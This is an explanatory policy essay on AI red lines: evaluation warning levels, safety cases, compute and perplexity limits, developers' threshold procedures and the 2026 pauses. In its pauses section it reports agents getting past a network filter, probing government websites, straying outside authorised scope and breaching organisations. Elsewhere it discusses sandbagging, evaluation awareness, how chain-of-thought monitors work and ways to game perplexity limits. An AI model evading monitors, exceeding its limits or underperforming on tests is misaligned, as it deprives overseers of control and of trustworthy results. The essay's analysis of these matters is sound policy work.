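Dividing the upper end of a confidence interval by the estimate gives a rough value for m. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an upper limit of 5 hours 50 minutes, so m is about 2.2 and the warning level falls to about 4.6 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 is much wider, so m is 5.5 and the warning level is about 1.8 hours. Weak elicitation or sandbagging could make m larger still, and confidence intervals don't account for either.

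The formula assumes smooth growth, but testers sometimes see sudden jumps. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in every run it finished. A regulator who tracked only whether models completed the range would have had no warning. Partial scores, such as the number of stages completed, give regulators a better chance of anticipating such a jump.

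### What wide margins and frequent tests cost

The simplest way to allow for unreliable tests is to set a warning level well below the red line, but this restricts models long before they are dangerous. GPT-5 had already passed a warning level of 1.8 hours in August 2025. With a doubling time of 4 months, models would take about 18 months to get from that level to a 40-hour line. If the warning level triggered a halt, developers would lose all the useful work models could do in the meantime, and they would press governments to raise it. Both problems would be much smaller if it triggered only closer testing.

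More frequent tests allow a narrower margin. A developer could test saved versions of a model throughout training and retest the finished model whenever it gets new tools. The computing cost can be small. A median run of Zero Energy cost $168, so 12 runs would cost around $2,000. Staff time is harder to find. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and its tracker listed no time horizon for three recent models, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

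Testers also run out of hard tasks. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on its first try. Replacing a suite makes old and new results harder to compare. When METR (2026) changed its suite in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available. Using the same tasks more often also makes their answers more likely to leak. Frequent testing does little about evaluation awareness, since a model that recognises a test once can recognise it again.

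### Safety cases

A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. Requiring one shifts the burden of proof to the developer, so a regulator doesn't have to wait for evaluators to show that the model is dangerous. British regulators already require safety cases from the operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms, and the IDAIS scientists proposed a similar burden of proof for AI.

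On self-copying, a developer might argue that the model failed every attempt to copy itself, and that the testers elicited its ability well, since further training on similar tasks didn't raise its score. The developer might add that even if the model could copy itself, the network would block a file as large as its weights, and a monitor would alert staff to the attempt. A reviewer can examine each claim separately and ask what would happen if it were false. In September 2026, METR's researchers similarly set out the claims that would have to hold for a monitor to be effective at blocking an agent's harmful actions.

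The strength of a safety argument depends on how its claims combine. If safety depends on four independent claims all being true, and each is 95 percent likely, the argument has only an 81 percent chance of holding. If either of two independent barriers would be enough alone, and each has a 5 percent chance of failing, both fail only one time in 400. But if the same blind spot could defeat both, for instance because the same AI system runs both the network filter and the monitor, the second barrier adds much less protection.

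METR had no robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and concluded from other evidence that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. If a safety case had been required, OpenAI would have had to produce a better measurement or show that its safeguards would work even if the true horizon were 270 hours.

This approach is the most demanding for developers. They have to pay for the research behind every claim, and release may be delayed for months while reviewers examine the evidence. For some risks, nobody may yet know how to make a convincing argument, so the requirement would amount to a ban until the science improves. Tests are still needed, because they supply much of the evidence. Developers also have a commercial reason to present their evidence favourably, so the requirement achieves little unless reviewers understand the work and have the power to refuse approval.

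Governments could reduce the burden by requiring a full safety case only for models that score above a warning level set well below the red line. Routine tests would be enough to clear weaker models. After a false alarm, the developer would have to write and defend a safety case, but would not have to shut down a harmless model.

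## Limits set by training compute or perplexity

Each test described so far checks for a particular danger, so someone has to anticipate the danger and build a test for it before the model arrives. Governments could instead limit a quantity that tracks how capable models are in general. The two candidates are training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

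Limits of this kind can also take effect earlier. A developer chooses its training compute before training starts and can track perplexity during training, whereas most capability tests begin once the weights exist and somebody could steal them. But neither quantity measures harm, so a limit will stop some harmless models and allow some dangerous ones.

### Counting training operations

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications. In an ordinary language model, each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) takes part in about six operations for every token of training text, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. So

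training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the estimate counts only that fraction.

An inspector who doesn't know the size of the model can estimate training compute from the hardware. For example, if a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and averaging 40 percent of that speed, the run uses about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer can make the same estimate before training starts.

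### Triggers in law and a much lower cap

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A developer that crosses any of these thresholds takes on legal duties but may keep training.

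*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The institute regards superintelligence built with current methods as a threat to human survival.

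| Rule | Training compute | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Legal duties |
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 | Legal duties |
| Scher and colleagues, strict threshold | Above 10^24 | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues, monitored threshold | 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |

The example model, trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, falls just below the EU trigger and far below the American ones, but it used nine times the compute that the proposed cap allows. Scher and colleagues note that some existing models also exceed the cap, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. They set the cap so low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think a cap that is too high would do far more damage than one that is too low.

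They would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the approval rule fairly soon but would struggle to break the ban.

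### The same ability for less compute

A fixed compute limit gets weaker every year because developers learn to do more with each operation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated how fast this happens. They trained small models using different combinations of the publicly known training methods and public training text of each year from 2019 to 2025, then compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a factor of 3.7.

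If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the compute that the same score took in 2019, so the requirement halved about every 13 months. The research that Lermen cites gives a faster rate, a halving every eight months. The table shows how long a given ability would take to fit within a smaller compute budget.

| Fall in compute needed | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 13 months |
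|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 27 months | 43 months |
| 100 times | 53 months | 86 months |

On these figures, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would need only 10^24 FLOP, the proposed cap, in four and a half to seven years. Scher and colleagues expect this, so their agreement also restricts research into better algorithms. The estimates are rough, though. Patel and Han trained models with at most 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the American triggers, and the gains at the frontier may be quite different.

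Anthropic has given more direct evidence that the legal triggers are out of date. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, often much less. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking since June for a trigger of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. By the table, that trigger would offset two to four years of efficiency gains.

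Developers can also improve a model by using more compute after training. A reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, does better on hard problems when it has longer to think, and a limit on training doesn't count the compute used for that thinking. So a cap on single training runs doesn't restrict how a large developer uses most of its chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects a company could stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26. But he considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning (training by reward on tasks that software or people can score) all use it. A cap on all the compute a company uses for research would therefore restrict the company much more than a cap on each run.

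### How log-perplexity works

Perplexity takes account of efficiency, because a developer that finds a better training method gets a better score from the same chips. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". She does this for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

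log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token in the text, and n is the number of tokens. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average is 1.15. Perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and researchers often call its logarithm, here 1.15, the pretraining loss.

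Developers have to measure perplexity on held-out text, which the model never saw in training. They do this after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning.

### OpenAI's figures and proposal

Developers had long kept their loss figures secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, published his company's figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. The last column of the table converts each score into the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct token.

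| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |
| Window where OpenAI expects new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

The differences look small, but Pachocki links them to large changes in what models can do. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises his examples. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason productively in writing. Strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, and it began getting one answer after another when it moved to a model at about 0.76. Nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which score. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70,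 and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

Models could reach that window soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If the faster rate continued from 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four, which is early 2027. At the older rate, it would take one and a half to two and a half years.

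The faster trend is based on a few models and one small collection of OpenAI's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published scores may not correct for the change. If the newer tokens are longer and so harder to predict, the change would have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later fall look more abrupt.

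Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Perplexity is relevant to these monitors because OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves the monitors less to read.

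This conditional red line is missing most of its components. The window of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of where new abilities will appear, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. Reuters, as relayed by International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), adds that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it. The missing milestone matters as much as the missing number, because a limit with no agreed way to lift it either becomes permanent or can be lifted whenever it is inconvenient.

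### Comparing models with different tokens

Different developers divide text into tokens differently, and this changes the score. Take two invented models, tested on the same text. Model A has a log-perplexity of 0.76, and its tokens are 4.0 bytes long on average (a byte is roughly one English letter). Model B scores 0.70, but its tokens are only 3.4 bytes long. To compare them, we divide each score by the length of its tokens, and by ln 2 (about 0.693) to convert natural logarithms into bits:

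bits per byte = log-perplexity / (0.693 × bytes per token)

| Model | Per token | Bytes per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 4.0 | 0.274 |
| B | 0.70 | 3.4 | 0.297 |

B's shorter tokens are easier to predict individually, so it scores better than A per token, but it has to predict more of them and scores worse per byte. A limit of 0.72 per token would stop B and allow A, although A predicts the text better.

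In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, David Manheim (Davidmanheim, 2026) says this would happen to Anthropic, which uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A simple limit per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the line than they are. Three OpenAI employees replied that the company wasn't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment is easy. The example shows that the arithmetic is easy, but Manheim objects that a company seeking a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule is unfair.

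The choice of test text is harder to correct for. OpenAI measures its models on its own code, so a model that trained on more code in a similar style would score better there without being more capable in general. Anthropic's published losses run from 0.313 for the first Claude model to 0.225 for an unreleased model of November 2026, but they aren't usefully comparable with OpenAI's. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared dataset for all the frontier companies. That seems right, provided the dataset is kept secret and includes many kinds of text.

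Some of any text is unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero. Pachocki points out that nobody knows where that floor is, and even a perfect dataset would not settle this. If the floor were 0.60, lowering log-perplexity from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.50, the same step would remove less than a third. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in log-perplexity to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor, so evenly spaced limits would allow increasingly large jumps in intelligence.

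### Progress after pretraining

Mint's *Explained* quotes two more weaknesses from his list. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, and it leaves out progress made after pretraining. That progress has turned out to be very large. On 4 December, Anthropic replied with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which compared OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

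| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but reinforcement learning made o3 far more capable than GPT-4o. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5. A loss limit would have done very little from 2023 to late 2025, when, Mowshowitz concludes, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models.

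Supporters can answer that the missing half is a reason to add a second limit, and Pachocki wrote "and other measurements". Larsen and colleagues make this argument, but they also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. If so, a perplexity limit would come too late to prevent automated research.

Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining alone could make AI less safe, because companies would give smaller pretrained models much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and if one rewards the wrong thing, heavy training magnifies the fault. 机器之心 reproduces his evidence, an automated audit of misaligned behaviour in four recent models. The scores, where lower is better, improve steadily with model size, from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to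 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most evaluation awareness, so it may have behaved well because it recognised the audit. Kaplan acknowledges this. He also accepts that stronger pretrained models may hide more of their reasoning, but he expects the models that monitor them to improve too.

### Making the score worse on purpose

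Developers normally want low perplexity. Under a limit, they would want their models to score worse, and they could easily make that happen. Larsen and colleagues describe the extreme case of a capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives any token containing Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite.

An auditor would notice that, but a milder version could be harder to spot. Suppose a model scores 0.70, and its developer trains it to give one token in every 200 a probability of one in a million instead of nearly one. Each of those tokens adds about 13.8 to the total, which raises the average by 0.07. The model now scores 0.77 and passes a limit that prohibits scores below 0.75, though it keeps almost all of its abilities.

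A company could get around a limit on pretraining loss without intending to. Kaplan points to ordinary technical choices that worsen the loss without weakening the finished model, such as how quickly the learning rate falls near the end of training, or whether the model trains for some goal besides predicting the next token. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a worse figure doesn't lose the company money. To score worse on an index of the finished model's abilities, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

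Davidmanheim still considers perplexity harder to game than most alternatives. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, then briefly train the model further to see whether hidden ability returns, as testers do when checking for sandbagging. These checks are workable, but they remove much of the simplicity that made a single number attractive.

### Research that continues under a limit

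A limit on finished models doesn't stop a company from finding better ways to train them. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a company that waits a year at the limit can get 2.8 times as much out of the same chips when the limit lifts. Its first new model could make up much of the lost time, and a rival who stole the unused methods wouldn't have to wait. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, considers this a basic flaw in limiting models instead of research. He would rather cap compute or delay the use of new models.

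Larsen and colleagues reply that almost every way of slowing AI down builds up something that companies can release later. If companies cap the compute they spend on research, for example, they can later return the freed compute to research. A delay still gives safety researchers more time, and governments could lift the limit gradually. On balance they support even a simple version of the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, but they would prefer one that also slowed research into pretraining.

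Other critics would drop the measure altogether. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that perplexity can't predict what an agent will do with access to real systems, and proposes testing behaviour in isolated environments instead. That would bring back the problems that a general measure was supposed to avoid. Perplexity seems more useful as an early warning, since a sharp fall across one company's models, measured the same way each time, is a good reason to test the next model thoroughly before anybody uses it.

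### Whether anyone has accepted a limit

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the proposal, and Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to base limits on. But The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found that neither the post nor TechCrunch's report on it mentioned another developer agreeing to the proposal. Microsoft's AI chief objected that companies' scores are not directly comparable.

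Anthropic's December reply went further than any other. In it, Kaplan published the company's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he did not accept a limit based on loss. He would keep loss as an early warning and track it alongside finished models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He gave no threshold for any of these.

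Both companies also made broader statements on 30 November. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, while Anthropic postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Anthropic tied the delay to its own safety and alignment standards, not to a level of compute or perplexity.

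## What developers do when a threshold is crossed

Developers generally decide for themselves what to do when a model reaches a threshold, as Anthropic did when it chose the length of its November delay. Developers' frontier safety policies set out a procedure, but it leaves room for judgement at almost every step.

### From a test result to a release

Suppose OpenAI's testers find that a new model matches the company's own experts on most of a set of difficult research tasks. People in the company then have to make five decisions.

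1. Testing: the testers decide whether they have drawn out the model's full ability or should spend another week trying.
2. Classification: the company decides whether the result meets its written definition. One way to reach OpenAI's top level for automated research is to build a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but the definition includes no score that would prove it.
3. Safeguards: the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, recommends safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The policy gives no figure for a sufficient reduction.
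4. Approval: the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.
5. Next stage: the company decides whether the model may move from isolated research environments to use by employees, and from there to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each move.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board and has no financial stake in the company. In both companies, the people who approve a model are also responsible for its commercial success.

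Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed leaves a lot of room for interpretation, even when the definition contains a number. Anthropic crosses its threshold for automated research if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research doubles the pace of progress. The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) narrows what counts as a doubling. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on a capability index. Good ideas have since become so scarce that the gain would have dropped to 4 points without AI, but AI's help keeps it at 10. AI has made progress two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be, yet this does not count as a doubling because the overall pace hasn't changed. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating. That reasoning makes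 sense if the danger is a runaway loop, but less sense if the danger is that people no longer understand the research, since AI would be contributing more than half of the progress.

### What the policies require at the top

The table compares the strictest rules of three developers. The Google DeepMind row follows its 2025 framework.

| Threshold | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
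| OpenAI, Critical | Halt until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Safeguards required even if no release is planned | Only once safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Anthropic, automated research | Delay required only in certain competitive situations | Public risk analysis within 30 days of finding that a model poses significantly greater risk | Risk analysis and executive approval |
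| Google DeepMind, research automation | Recommended security level for the weights | Safety review before large-scale use | Safety review |

OpenAI's rule is the strictest on paper because it restricts training directly. One level down, at High, its policy mostly restricts release. A model rated High in biology needs secure weights during development and safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. A model rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before employees use it on a large scale. For a model rated High in AI research, the policy requires only security controls, even though such a model could do most of its damage inside the company.

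At its highest threshold, Anthropic promises measures that include keeping complete logs of critical development activity, using AI to search them for signs of sabotage, and running research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. It also says what a developer should be able to show at that point, such as a strong argument that even a malicious employee could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. However, it recommends that standard to the whole industry and says it can't commit to meeting it alone.

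When a model crosses a threshold, developers often restrict its release instead of halting. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI rated a specialised hacking model Critical and released it to selected customers on 5 November 2026. OpenAI's researchers had already used the model to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that the browser's maker classified as high severity, and to help develop working exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws, 588 of them previously unknown.

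### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's policy used to be much firmer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The original 2023 version, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that developers' policies share.

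Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Anthropic gave a collective action problem as its reason, meaning that choices that make sense for each developer leave everyone worse off. The total risk from AI depends on what all developers do. If one careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

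Critics objected more to the broken promise than to the reasoning. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had invited him to hold it accountable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi concluded that Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments and would rely on arguments it found reasonable, but he preferred that it do so openly rather than silently. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes an initial reaction that was "rather negative", but notes that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place.

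Anthropic has a good case that a promise it would break under pressure is worth little. Its argument about how far a pause would set it back is weaker, because that depends on the pause's length. A company that stops for a year may well fall out of the leading group, but one that stops for a month probably won't, and the old pledge would have let Anthropic resume as soon as its safeguards were ready. Anthropic could have kept an unconditional pledge to pause for a limited time, say 60 days, and made only longer pauses depend on what its rivals do.

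Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. The April version made explicit that the company may pause whenever it sees fit, but did not require it to. Later changes gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews and narrowed the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

The current policy still obliges Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both of which concern models that cross the threshold for automated research.

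- Anthropic is clearly ahead: it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Competitors are careful: Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

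Neither clause applies in a close race against a careless competitor. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in that situation, but the danger may also be greatest then. The second clause is also weak because, if every company adopted it and waited for strong evidence of the others' safety, none would have to act first.

These clauses became relevant in November 2026, when Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Probably neither clause required a delay. OpenAI was also automating its research quickly, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor was close, and outsiders had no strong evidence that every close competitor was safe. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next flagship model therefore looks voluntary.

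OpenAI said in the marginal risk section of its 2025 framework that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Marginal risk is the extra danger that one company's model adds to the danger others already create. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind likewise warned in 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

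Arguments from marginal risk can be individually correct and still lead to a bad result. Suppose five companies each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that if it stopped alone, four fifths of the danger would remain. If all five continue for that reason, the full 5 percent remains. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any decision to go ahead in which marginal risk plays a major role. The company must also publish its comparison with competitors, subject to redactions.

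### The pauses of 2026

Developers stopped work several times in 2026, even though their policies rarely obliged them to.

| What stopped | How long | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Hugging Face incident |
| OpenAI: work on GPT-6 Astra that fell short of new security rules | From 7 August, resumed piece by piece | Possible crossing of the Critical cyber threshold |
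| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Both of the above |
| Anthropic: riskier reinforcement learning environments and external cyber tests | Several weeks for the environments, reported on 31 August | Apparently incidents during its own tests |
| OpenAI: training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | From September, with no announced end date | Agents evading restrictions |
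| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Still held back in mid-November | Model strayed outside its authorised scope in tests |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks from 30 November | The company's own safety standards |

Only the restrictions on Astra clearly began with a written capability threshold. The August decisions overlapped, and OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But OpenAI later said the two-week pause was a response to the incident, meant to give it time to isolate its training systems and expand monitoring. Immediately after the attack, it had also stopped its models from running code or reaching the internet in its research clusters. It soon restored a restricted way to run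 code, then examined each job before letting it resume.

Anthropic reported its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The most likely reason for the pause is that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, which Anthropic had disclosed a month earlier.

Two accounts of OpenAI's September pause attribute it to agents' actions rather than their evaluation scores, but disagree about which actions. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the pause to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press connected the pause with agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

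OpenAI does not seem to have announced when this pause ended, but the company must have lifted at least part of it, because in November AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra for hours at a time on simulated networks, which requires the model to use tools. OpenAI's account of 18 November describes its research stage as current practice, with training cut off from the live internet, and RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that by 1 December the company was describing the pause as past experience. Training has therefore probably resumed too, though outsiders can't tell when, or whether some of it is still on hold.

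OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also fell outside its written thresholds. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the model did not reliably stay within the limits users set. OpenAI's framework has thresholds for biology, cyber and self-improvement, but none for following users' limits. A government that copied companies' capability thresholds into law would miss most of the causes in the table unless it added limits on model behaviour.

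OpenAI now uses one such limit internally. Software monitors its most capable models during training and during tests in which they use tools. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on showing that the work is safe, as the IDAIS scientists wanted, but only for a single job at a time.

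OpenAI plans to rewrite its framework to cover training as well as release, but the 2025 version still applied in late October. By November the company required safety cases and stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training, so its practice went further than its published thresholds. This probably made its models safer, but it left outsiders without a settled text to judge the next decision by.

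### Why pausing alone is unattractive

These pauses lasted weeks. The table illustrates why a longer one is harder, using two companies, A and B, that must each decide whether to pause for a year. The first number is the value of the outcome to A, and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
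| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Developers A and B both prefer a joint pause, worth 3 each, to both continuing, worth 1 each. But if B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both continue and get 1 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin thinks the leading companies see their position this way.

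Each company still gains by breaking a promise to pause, so a promise alone doesn't solve the problem, but a penalty can. Suppose a company loses 2 points if an inspector catches it breaking the agreement. The company then does worse on average by continuing than by pausing, whatever the other company does, as long as the inspector catches more than half of violations. With a penalty of 4 points, the inspector needs to catch only a little more than a quarter.

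The companies' interests may also be more closely aligned than the table suggests. If A believes that winning a careless race could end in a catastrophe that would harm A too, continuing while B pauses might be worth 2 to A instead of 4. A would then prefer to pause if it were confident enough that B would pause. If p is the chance that B pauses, pausing is worth 3p to A and continuing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so pausing is better when p is more than one half. Reliable information about B could then be enough to persuade A to pause, without any penalty.

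There is evidence for both versions. On 30 November OpenAI said it would rather do without superintelligent AI than risk losing control of humanity's future, which fits the second. But Martin points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that investors would punish a slowdown. Shares in AI companies fell after the September calls for restraint.

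Companies can also decide more than once whether to pause. If one company pauses for two weeks and its rival doesn't follow, it has lost two weeks and can resume. Companies could build confidence in each other through a series of short, matched pauses, each risking much less than a year-long one. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, but a company can train a model for months without outsiders noticing.

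### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the rate at which its best models improve in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside companies, coordination between developers, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could introduce on its own. Amodei asked the US government to mediate talks between developers, or at least enable them with a narrow antitrust waiver.

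Pacing development is a smaller request than pausing it. Martin attributes the choice of pacing over pausing to fatalism in the industry, where people assume somebody will eventually build any technology that is possible. If they are right, an indefinite halt is impractical, but a delay could still give developers time to put safeguards in place.

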